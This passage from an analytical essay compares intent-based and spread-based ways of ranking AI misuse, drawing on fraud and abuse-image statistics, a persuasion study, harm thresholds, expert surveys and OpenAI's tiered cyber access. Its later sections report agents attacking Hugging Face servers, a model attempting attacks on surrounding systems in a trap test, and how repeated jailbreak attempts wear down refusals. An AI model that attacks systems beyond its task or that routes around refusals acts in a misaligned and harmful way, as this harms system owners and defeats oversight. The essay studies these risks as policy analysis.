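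If the total rose by only 14 per cent while videos rose so much, the number of still images must have fallen, from roughly 7,000 in 2024 to 4,600 in 2025. Analysts assessed 6,310 illegal still images in the first half of 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. These figures count only what analysts found and assessed, so they may change with where analysts look. One offender can also produce a large set showing the same child, so the figures are better evidence that the material is spreading than of how much exists.

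Children also report images of themselves to Report Remove, a service that blocks intimate images of under-18s. In the first half of 2026, British children sent it 420 reports in which they believed at least some of the imagery was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. Some of the fakes may come from ordinary photo editing, and not all the images met the legal definition of abuse material.

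The intent test is slightly awkward here because Anderljung and Hazell's definition requires the maker to intend a harmful outcome, and a man who makes such images only for himself might say he meant no harm. British law avoids the problem by making the images illegal whatever the maker's purpose.

### AI persuasion against expert humans

The best evidence on persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, first released in June 2026 and later revised. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either an AI system or a human who was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. Nobody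 told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool and then returned. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI persuaders were leading models from several companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

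| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion, compared with the control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of humans.

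The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was giving them false information.

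In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, and they increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. This was legitimate fundraising, so no definition would call it misuse, but a fraudster also needs to persuade strangers by text to hand over money. The stakes were tiny, so the result does not show that AI would be three times as good as human canvassers at getting people to hand over their savings.

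The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

### How much harm each threshold requires

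Bostrom's threshold is 1.2 billion deaths, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Companies and legislators use much lower thresholds. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

California's threshold for catastrophic risk is lower still, and its definition is narrower. California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping its developer's or user's control; or, without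 meaningful human oversight, committing a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

The exact figures are a political choice. An earlier draft of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

The table compares the $893 million of AI-linked fraud with the monetary part of each threshold. "Hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, and world output is assumed to be $120 trillion a year, as before.

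| Threshold | People | Money | Increase needed in AI-linked fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's devastation | 1.2 billion deaths | over $60 trillion a year for more than a decade | about 67,000 times, every year |
| OpenAI's severe harm | thousands of deaths or grave injuries | at least $200 billion | about 220 times |
| California's catastrophic risk | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | over $1 billion in one incident | about 1.1 times, if it were one incident |

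At $40,000 per victim, fraud would need about 5 million victims to reach OpenAI's figure and 1.5 billion victims a year, nearly one in five people alive, to reach Bostrom's. Even these comparisons overstate the harm from fraud, because most of the money is transferred rather than destroyed, as with a ransom.

Counting losses more fully would not close the gap with Bostrom's threshold. If all the online crime losses reported in the United States in 2025 had involved AI, and victims had reported only a tenth of what they lost, the total would be about $209 billion. That reaches OpenAI's figure, but Bostrom's is nearly 290 times as large.

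The annual total is close to California's billion-dollar threshold, but it combines more than 22,000 separate complaints, and the average one would have to be 25,000 times larger to reach the threshold as a single incident. Scams in which a person uses AI to write the messages also fall outside the kinds of incident the law lists, however much is stolen, because a person is directing the model. A fraud that an AI agent ran by itself could qualify, since the list includes "theft by false pretense". The legislature did not define "single incident", so it is unclear whether one agent's campaign against 25,000 people would count as one incident or 25,000. The law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes the law as aimed at catastrophe rather than at more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

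Sexual images are harder to place than fraud because they cause neither deaths nor large financial losses by themselves. OpenAI probably did not mean "grave injury" to include sexual humiliation. If the term did include it, the number of children contacting Report Remove, one service in one country, would reach 2,000 in under two and a half years at the present rate. The images would then exceed OpenAI's threshold for people while remaining near zero on the other two measures, so their placement depends heavily on which injuries a definition counts.

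### Whether small harms can add up

Fraud isn't a Type-1 vulnerability, even though many small harms can add up to an enormous one. Bostrom does count moderate harm as Type-1 when it is extremely easy to cause, but by moderate harm he means the loss of a city, caused by the apocalyptic residual. Fraudsters don't belong to that group, because they want to live comfortably on the proceeds.

Type-2b, in which many ordinary people each do slight damage that adds up, fits fraud and persuasion better. Scammers who make everyone suspicious of phone calls and campaigners who flood the internet with persuasive falsehoods have much the same incentives as the drivers and factory owners in Bostrom's climate example.

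What matters is how long each piece of damage lasts. Suppose each new contribution does harm $h$, and that a share $k$ of the accumulated harm remains when the next one arrives. The total then approaches

$$S = h + kh + k^2h + \dots = \frac{h}{1-k}$$

If $k$ is close to 1, small contributions build up to a very large total. Carbon dioxide behaves roughly like this because much of it stays in the air for centuries. For AI persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 14 per cent of the effect remained at a follow-up typically ten months later. One conversation every ten months would therefore build up to about 15 points, hardly more than the 12.9 points from a single conversation.

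The case that persuasive effects accumulate depends on how often people talk to persuasive systems. If the effect fades at a steady rate, about 82 per cent of it survives each month, and a conversation every month would build it up to about 72 points. That is too high to believe, since many people don't have 72 points left to move and a repeated argument presumably persuades less each time. Hackenburg and colleagues say the effect of repeated conversations still needs testing.

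Swinging an election takes much less accumulation, because a small shift at the right moment can decide it. The change in a candidate's share of the vote is roughly the share of voters reached multiplied by the effect on each. If a campaign held such conversations with a tenth of the electorate on the day before the vote, and a point of opinion were worth a point of vote share, its candidate would gain about 1.3 points, enough to settle a close race. If the conversations took place months earlier, the gain would be about 0.2 points. The 1.3-point estimate is probably too high, since the experiments covered policy proposals rather than candidates, participants were paid to chat for a median of 14 minutes, and a rival campaign could use AI too.

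A stolen election could be a disaster for a country without causing anywhere near 1.2 billion deaths. It could contribute indirectly to devastation by putting a reckless leader in charge of nuclear weapons or helping someone establish a lasting tyranny, but those dangers belong with Type-2a and Bostrom's existential version of the hypothesis. The evidence covers only the first step, that AI can change opinions.

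There is less evidence on trust. To reach the threshold, mistrust would have to halve world output for a decade, which even the Great Depression did not come close to doing. People also respond to fraud, for example by checking a caller's identity or insisting on meeting in person. These precautions make trade slower and more expensive, but even a loss of a few per cent of output, though serious, would be far below the threshold. Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure trust in institutions, but their finding that people rarely notice false claims gives some reason to worry about it.

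Persuasion could affect Type-1 risk more directly by increasing $r$, the share of people willing to commit mass murder. AI that can recruit without tiring might also make it easier to assemble the apocalyptic groups that Kallenborn and Ackerman consider rare. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. But persuading people to believe a conspiracy theory, or shifting their views on British policy by 13 points, is far from persuading them to help kill millions. Under the log-uniform prior, a larger $r$ would also add only modestly to the risk.

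### What a high threshold leaves out

OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get proportionate attention, and that its safeguards also address many lesser harms. This is a reasonable defence of having a threshold. Ignoring harms below it would be a different policy, with three drawbacks.

Fraud losses have already happened and been counted, at least roughly, whereas nobody can measure the chance of devastation. Ten years of lost output at Bostrom's threshold would come to about $600 trillion, so a chance of one in 670,000 a year would have the same average yearly cost as all the AI-linked fraud reported in 2025. Anybody who thinks the real chance is one in a thousand will reasonably put devastation first, but if that estimate is a thousand times too high, fraud would rank first.

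Another is the people already harmed. Americans over 60 reported losing about $7.7 billion to online crime in 2025, 37 per cent more than the year before, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Only some of that involved AI. A threshold measured in deaths gives no weight to these people, or to a child whose classmates are passing round a fake picture of her, however many such victims there are.

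The third is warning, because criminals often adopt a new ability before anybody uses it for something worse, and fraud and abuse show how quickly it has spread. The IWF's count of AI videos rose from 13 to 3,443 in a year, which suggests how fast realistic video became available to people with bad motives and no special skill in film-making. The same tools can imitate an official or a company director, and an attacker who needs a password or a restricted chemical may find it easier to deceive an employee than to break in.

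Developers can lose this warning because of how they sort risks. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI removed manipulation from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI said it would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations after release. Hackenburg and colleagues published their first results fourteen months later. Terms of service may be the right way to handle a dishonest campaign, but they do not bind someone who runs another company's open-weight model, and monitoring starts only once a model is in use.

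## How the two tests rank the same cases

Definitions of misuse sort cases but don't rank them, so comparing the two tests requires a ranking rule for each. In the table below, a case ranks higher by intent the more clearly the people involved meant harm, on the legal scale from intent down through recklessness and negligence to accident. A case ranks higher by spread the closer it could come to a Type-1 vulnerability if the ability reached everyone likely to get it. Ranking by spread takes some guesswork, and other people might reasonably swap neighbouring cases.

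| Case | Harmful intent | Empowered actors | Harm per act | Misuse? | Rank by intent | Type-1? | Rank by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI help with biological weapons | yes | tens of thousands, perhaps far more with AI | possibly millions of deaths or more | yes | 1= | possibly, in future | 1 |
| AI tools for cyberattack | yes | many and growing | mostly stolen money and data | yes | 1= | not on present evidence | 2 |
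| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | no, though California alleges negligence | a few developers | dozens of servers entered | no | 5 | no | 3 |
| Drug-discovery model that designed toxins | no | many can run the search, few can make the product | none (13 deaths in the Tokyo sarin attack) | no | 6 | no | 4 |
| Fraud, fake images and persuasion | yes | almost anyone | about $40,000 per AI-linked complaint | yes | 1= | no | 5 |
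| Spying, surveillance and face databases | disputed | a few states and companies | from one firm's secrets to a whole population watched | partly | 4 | no | 6 |

Biological weapons rank first on both tests. Anyone who makes a pathogen to kill people clearly intends harm, and this is the only one of the six cases in which a single success could kill millions. Biological weapons are still only a possible Type-1 vulnerability, because the evidence that AI enables novices to complete the laboratory work is weak.

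The thieves and extortionists who use AI to break into networks also intend the harm they do, so they tie for first by intent. They rank second by spread because AI already lets people with little skill carry out such attacks. No attack so far has come close to causing devastation, and the public tests don't show that anyone could keep essential services down for years.

Nobody wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face, but the case ranks just above a blameless accident by intent, in fifth place, because OpenAI's safeguards were allegedly inadequate. Strictly, Bostrom's Type-1 does not apply to an attack without a malicious person behind it. The case ranks third by spread because of what similar agents could do for someone with a target once outsiders can run them. That rank is the most debatable in the table.

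The chemists' search for toxins ranks last by intent because they did it as a warning. Almost anyone could run the software, but making and releasing a nerve agent is hard and the victims do not infect others, so the case ranks fourth by spread. If a poisoner ran the same search, it would rank joint first by intent and still fourth by spread.

Fraud ties for first by intent but ranks fifth by spread. Almost anyone can commit it, but each act does far too little damage to rank higher. State and corporate abuse ranks fourth by intent because intent varies across its cases. The Chinese police meant to control the people they named, whereas Clearview wanted customers. The category ranks last by spread because the actors are few and were already powerful.

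### Why the orders differ

Sorting by intent separates the guilty from the careless, as a court must, but it doesn't measure the scale of the harm. A thousand fraudsters and one person with a pathogen are equally guilty of intending harm. Bostrom's test multiplies the small fraction of people who are malicious by the growing number of people who have the means to cause harm.

A worked example shows how fast this can happen. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens. They expect AI assistants to raise the number by orders of magnitude. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one capable person in a million is willing to use the ability for mass murder, and that each person's willingness is independent of everyone else's. The earlier formula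 for at least one success in many attempts also gives the chance that at least one person is both capable and willing:

| Capable people | Willing share | Expected number who are both | Chance that there is at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 in a million | 0.03 | 3 per cent |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 3 | 95 per cent |
| 3 million | 1 in 2 million | 1.5 | 78 per cent |

With 30,000 capable people, there is probably nobody to worry about. With 3 million there almost certainly is, although no one has become more malicious. Halving the willing share at that point lowers the chance only from 95 to 78 per cent, and getting back to 3 per cent would mean cutting the share a hundredfold. With 30,000 capable people, by contrast, halving the share would halve the chance, from 3 to 1.5 per cent. (Bostrom's figure of 5 to 10 per cent for the same halving has a different source, namely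 uncertainty about how many attackers devastation would take.)

In their 2023 overview, Hendrycks and colleagues say that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people who could create one. The expected number of attackers is proportional to that number, and it rises a hundredfold in the example. The chance of at least one attacker is only roughly proportional, and only while that chance is small. Here it rises about 32 times, because it cannot go above 100 per cent.

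The example also leaves out whether an attack happens or succeeds. Someone who is able and willing may never try, or may fail. If each able and willing person makes one attempt with a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 0.15 per cent with 30,000 capable people and 14 per cent with 3 million. Motives still matter a good deal at 3 million, because halving the willing share cuts the chance from 14 per cent to 7. With 300 million capable people, at least one success would be almost certain, and halving the willing share would still leave the chance above 99.9 per cent. So the claim that motives hardly matter depends on there being enough competent attempts.

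The assumption that newly capable people are as willing to cause harm as those who were already capable could be wrong in either direction. Gaining the ability may itself make people more willing. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) compares the costs and benefits of a chemical attack for small groups that already have the motive. Most may still decide against it, but cheaper fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular purpose) would lead some groups that were close to attacking to try it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also predicted that AI might make actors more willing to carry out certain attacks, as well as letting more of them attack, more often and against more targets.

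There are also reasons to expect less willingness. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that terrorist groups with close ties to a local population depend on it for recruits, money and legitimacy, and could lose all three through indiscriminate slaughter. Such groups may be the most likely to have the organisation an attack requires, but among the least likely to want to carry one out. However, the same paper predicts that wars between smaller powers will enlarge the pool of radicalised people with operational experience. If the 2.97 million newcomers in the example were only a tenth as willing as the original 30,000, the chance that somebody is both able and willing would fall from 95 per cent to about 28 per cent, which is still nine times the starting figure.

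When the actors are few, their motives matter more than their number. Bostrom remarks that a handful of actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would not be so alarming if only one in a million such actors would choose to do it. At that rate, the chance that at least one of nine nuclear states was willing would be about one in 110,000. If a crisis instead gave each state an independent 10 per cent chance of striking, the chance of at least one strike would be 61 per cent. To judge state threats, we therefore have to consider incentives, which a count of empowered actors leaves out.

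The same multiplication applies to careless people, whom the intent test leaves out. In their 2023 overview, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine research teams deciding whether to release an AI system that could speed up medicine but also help somebody make a bioweapon. The system is released if even one team thinks the benefits outweigh the risks, so the least cautious team decides for everybody. If 20 teams each had a 5 per cent chance of misjudging this, the chance of at least one bad release would be 64 per cent, even if no researcher was malicious. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss this under "malicious use", which they define by intent, and say that recklessness can be equally dangerous. It seems hard to keep recklessness out of a category based on intent when the subject is how disasters happen.

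### How 272 experts rated the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Delphi study in which AI specialists rated the deliberate use of AI as a weapon and the dangerous abilities of AI systems as separate risks. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's ratings and reasons. This one recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

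The study covered 24 risks. For each one within their expertise, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss, which is far below Bostrom's threshold. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations take no additional measures against AI risks ("business as usual") and once assuming that they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them ("pragmatic mitigations").

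Four of the five risks that the experts rated most severe bear on the six cases:

| Risk | Mean severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95 per cent interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5 per cent (16.9 to 26.4) | 12 per cent |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0 per cent (15.1 to 27.5) | 12 per cent |
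| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6 per cent (12.0 to 21.6) | 7 per cent |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0 per cent (12.1 to 24.8) | 11 per cent |

With mitigations, mean severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for every risk. The chance of catastrophe fell most for the risks that started highest. Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons, which the study's results cannot distinguish: experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, measures may already be under way, or the higher chances may simply have had further to fall.

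Saeri and colleagues explain in a footnote how the first two rows differ. A harm belongs under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could come about through misuse, misalignment or accident alike. They admit that the two overlap in practice, and that an AI system helping somebody make a bioweapon could plausibly go in both. The classification they borrowed puts weapons and cyberattacks under malicious actors and misuse, and dangerous capabilities under the safety and failures of AI systems.

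So the first category depends on a human user and the second on what the system can do. That is close to the contrast between the two tests, but "dangerous capabilities" differs from Type-1 because its definition doesn't include how many people have access. A dangerous system locked inside one laboratory would fit it as well as one that anybody can download. The experts did consider spread, though. One wrote that "once such capabilities proliferate, containment becomes infeasible", and others mentioned open models and help for novices.

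The scores for the two categories are practically the same. The chances of catastrophe differ by half a point, and the intervals are about ten points wide, so the study gives no reason to rank one category above the other. One might expect dangerous capabilities to score clearly higher, because it covers unintended failures as well as misuse. Perhaps the experts had much the same disasters in mind for both. The panels also differed, since 120 experts claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks. In addition, weapons and cyberattacks includes some weapons that armies would use exactly as intended.

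The gap was wider on a separate question, open to experts of every speciality, which asked them to choose the three risks that worried them most. The category of weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, while 21.6 per cent chose dangerous capabilities. This may be because a danger with an identifiable perpetrator comes to mind more easily, although Saeri and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

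These numbers are averages of expert opinion, and the intervals show how much the average might move with a different sample of similar experts. The intervals would be just as narrow if the whole profession were wrong. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. They also deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

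The result depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, and that one tournament set the bar at 800 million deaths, which is much nearer to Bostrom's 1.2 billion. Even the upper estimate is about a sixtieth of the Delphi figure for either category, so 21 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of devastation in Bostrom's sense.

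At the other end, the financial threshold is low enough for ordinary crime to pass it. Several experts put the catastrophic level at $20 billion a year, apparently dividing the $100 billion over the five years. On that reading, the nearly $21 billion in online crime losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025, whether or not AI was involved, would by themselves be a catastrophe. An expert who used that reading and one who pictured a million deaths from a pandemic could have given similar answers about very different events.

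Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the weapons category also combines national autonomous-weapons programmes with lone actors misusing off-the-shelf tools. For Bostrom, the distinction between the two is the most important one. The study took place before the attack on Hugging Face and the release of the strongest models of 2026, so the experts might answer differently now.

### Where the tests agree, and where each goes wrong

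The two tests agree best on AI-assisted bioterrorism, where a person with the worst motives gains an ability that only a few specialists used to have. Both also rank cyberattack tools high and the chemists' experiment low. A government using either test would worry about bioterrorism and cyberattack tools, though for different reasons.

The spread test ranks dangers from states too low. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI-enabled weapons that could let one country suddenly destroy a rival's critical infrastructure, or even gain what they call a strategic monopoly, meaning complete dominance over its rivals, including nuclear ones. Perhaps only one or two governments could do this, so ranking dangers by how many people could cause them would put this one last. Yet the Delphi panel put power centralization among its five most severe risks, and it was the second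 most common choice as a top concern. Bostrom puts such dangers under Type-2a, so using Type-1 by itself as a general ranking of AI risk would be a mistake.

It also fails on everyday harm such as fraud. The Delphi results show a similar gap between scale and everyday concerns. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but only twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may have missed some of what the experts cared about.

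The intent test misses accidents, because nobody intends them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough ability and access to escape human control. Misalignment or a malfunction is then enough to trigger a loss of control. In this account, as in Bostrom's, ability and access come first, and a trigger is to be expected sooner or later. If the chance of a trigger were 2 per cent a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one over 30 years would be about 45 per cent. Looking for culprits would not reveal this danger before a disaster, and might not reveal it afterwards.

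The intent test also treats unequal threats alike, and adding a measure of harm only partly corrects this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls technology "an amplifier of intentions" and estimates how many people one person could harm in different ages: perhaps 5 with a rock, 100 with a bomb, and 250,000 with a nuclear weapon in 1945. Measuring harm this way distinguishes a forger from a mass murderer, but the last figure describes the power of a state, not of one person. A weapon that kills 250,000 people is a different sort of threat when a million people have it than when one government does, even if all its possible users have equally bad intentions.

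## Which safeguards each ranking puts first

Almost every safeguard against AI-enabled harm lowers one of the five terms in the earlier formula, $E = N \times r \times a \times q \times D$. The terms are the number of people able to attack ($N$), the share of them who are willing ($r$), the number of attempts each willing person makes ($a$), the chance that an attempt succeeds ($q$), and the harm per success ($D$).

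| Safeguard | Main term it lowers | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Usage rules, account bans and prosecution | willing share, $r$ | the attacker doesn't fear punishment or switches to another model |
| Refusals and classifiers | chance of success, $q$ | the attacker keeps trying or runs a model without them |
| Identity checks, tiered access and withheld weights | people able to attack, $N$ | somebody releases an equally capable open model |
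| Screening of DNA orders | chance of success, $q$ | a supplier doesn't screen or the attacker owns a synthesis machine |
| Vaccines, early detection and software patches | harm per success, $D$ | they arrive after the damage |

Some safeguards lower two terms. An account ban may deter the user, and it lowers $a$ by ending their attempts on that service. A patch limits how far an attack spreads and makes the next break-in less likely to succeed.

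Halving any one term halves the expected harm, so the formula alone gives no reason to prefer one safeguard over another. But safeguards differ in how far they can lower their terms. The threat of prison can reduce fraud a good deal, because fraudsters want to enjoy the money, but it hardly affects someone who is ready to die. In the earlier example, keeping an ability among 30,000 specialists instead of letting it reach 3 million people cuts $N$ a hundredfold.

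A safeguard that stops only some attackers can work well against crime but do little against Type-1 vulnerabilities, where very large cuts matter most. Bostrom's argument about halving the apocalyptic residual applies to the other terms too, so an identity check that turned away half of the willing attackers would remove only 5 to 10 per cent of the risk. In the earlier example with 10,000 attackers, even a tenfold cut in any term would remove only about a quarter of the risk. The same identity check would halve the losses from fraud, because each fraud adds separately to the total harm.

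### Bostrom on the remedies

Bostrom thinks most of the usual remedies only partly protect against easy destruction. His story of the glass-and-battery bomb showed that secrecy only delays the spread of a discovery and that the materials may already be everywhere. He adds that no punishment deters the whole apocalyptic residual, and that extra caution by one developer does almost nothing if others are less careful.

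He is more hopeful about changing the order in which technologies arrive. His principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. For example, he would discourage research into laser isotope separation, which could make bomb material easier to produce, and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. Even if every dangerous technology arrives eventually, a defence that comes first lowers $D$ before $N$ rises. This doesn't help for long if the defence is much harder to develop than the weapon.

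Bostrom's general remedy, preventive policing, would push $q$ close to zero even if many people remained able and willing to attack. Every state would have to take part, because a pathogen released in one country could reach all the others. He compares a state that declined, perhaps out of respect for its citizens' privacy, to a failed state that gives terrorists a safe haven.

He acknowledges serious drawbacks. Besides the danger of repression discussed earlier, constant monitoring might make people guarded and conventional. A world authority strong enough to compel every state would also be a single point of failure if a harmful ideology captured it. For biology he also suggests narrower measures, such as background checks on staff in some laboratories and licences for amateur biotechnology, which give partial protection with much smaller drawbacks.

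### Weighing lost benefit against prevented misuse

Companies and regulators mostly face smaller decisions, such as whether to block a kind of request. In their 2023 paper, Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a "Misuse Chain", in which someone acquires a capability and uses it, the use causes harm, and society responds. Societies usually act late in the chain, by limiting the harm or punishing the culprit, because by then they know what the person did. Restricting a capability happens earlier and tends to affect more innocent users.

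Anderljung and Hazell call this problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and propose multiplying four ratios to assess it:

$$\frac{\text{misuses}}{\text{uses}} \times \frac{\text{harm per misuse}}{\text{value per use}} \times \frac{\text{share of misuses caught}}{\text{share of uses caught}} \times \frac{\text{effect on a caught misuse}}{\text{effect on a caught use}}$$

The first two make up the Value Ratio and the last two the Targetedness Ratio. (One sentence in the paper inverts the Targetedness Ratio, but the formula makes sense only in this form.) Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost. If the result is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the benefit it takes from users, before counting the cost of running it.

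An OpenAI classifier for recognising AI-written text caught 26 per cent of it and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of other text. If a filter for dangerous requests were no better, it would block dangerous requests at 2.9 times the rate of honest ones. Suppose also that blocking a request removed all its value or harm, and that one request in 1,000 came from a fraudster. The filter would then prevent more harm than the good it blocked only if the average fraudulent request did more than about 350 times as much harm as an honest one does good.

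If one request in a billion came from somebody planning a pandemic, the filter would block about 350 million honest requests for each dangerous one it caught. Suppose an honest request is worth $1 and the dangerous one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to 10 million deaths, for an expected toll of 10,000 lives. Even at only $1 million a life, the harm prevented would be worth about 29 times the benefit lost. All these inputs except the classifier's are invented, but they show how severity can justify a blunt filter for pathogens that would be hard to defend for emails.

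Anderljung and Hazell reach similar conclusions in their case studies. For software that designs toxins, they favour access through an interface that blocks highly toxic results, with an approval process for researchers who need those results. They think controls on chemical ingredients and synthesis companies probably matter more. Image filters are clumsy, since one that blocks violent prompts may miss a request for a horse lying in red liquid. They see more promise in invisible watermarks, which barely affect honest users and help platforms label fakes. Phishing emails are hard for a model to distinguish from marketing ones, so they suggest logging suspicious requests and investigating users who keep making them.

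They use intent to decide what counts as misuse, but they weigh misuse by how many cases there are and how much harm each does. Their test would therefore put controls on biological tools well ahead of controls on writing tools, as the ranking by spread does.

### How OpenAI restricts its strongest cyber tools

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra would soon be widely available, but that only a small group of testers could at first use it for advanced cybersecurity work. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI declined to name them.

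By the end of November OpenAI had three levels of access. OpenAI's help page for Daybreak, its programme for security professionals, shows that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra has standard safeguards for ordinary users and for the programme's lower tier, Daybreak Blue. The same model refuses fewer requests only for organisations approved for Daybreak Red, which individuals can't apply for. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, needs separate approval.

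This mainly limits $N$, the number of people with the full capability. But OpenAI chooses those people partly by their identity, trustworthiness and intended use, so access also depends on a judgement about intent. Suppliers of synthetic DNA also consider both the capability and the customer, checking orders for known pathogens and screening the people who place them. Checking for known pathogens is weakest against newly designed ones, which could do the most damage.

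For everyone else, OpenAI relies on refusals. In its tests of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 59 per cent. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts would get at least one answer from Astra 59 per cent of the time, and from Sol 99.5 per cent. If OpenAI closed the account after three attempts, Astra's figure would fall to 23 per cent. Stopping a patient attacker therefore also takes monitoring and bans, although one answer is rarely enough for an attack. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's admission that it adjusted both new models' refusals after their resistance to such tricks had got worse.

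OpenAI also guards against attacks that no user asked for. It used the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face attack as a trap to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. Monitoring software can stop a task when it detects unauthorised actions. The intent test would give no reason to build either the trap or the monitoring software, because there is no malicious person to stop.

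California's 2025 law on advanced models also covers more than malicious use, since two of its three kinds of incident can happen without a malicious user. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but it doesn't stop them from releasing a model's weights.

These restrictions also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many of them were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safeguards might flag legitimate work. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, relaying TechCrunch, reported that some researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight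 models with the safeguards removed.

Giving defenders access to AI models can help them find and fix many software flaws. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and its maker, Mozilla, has fixed many of them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). A search of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, cost $1.2 million and produced patches for 948 potential flaws, The Vanguard USA reported. That is about $1,300 per potential flaw, so a government could afford to patch a great many.

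### Limiting who has dangerous AI

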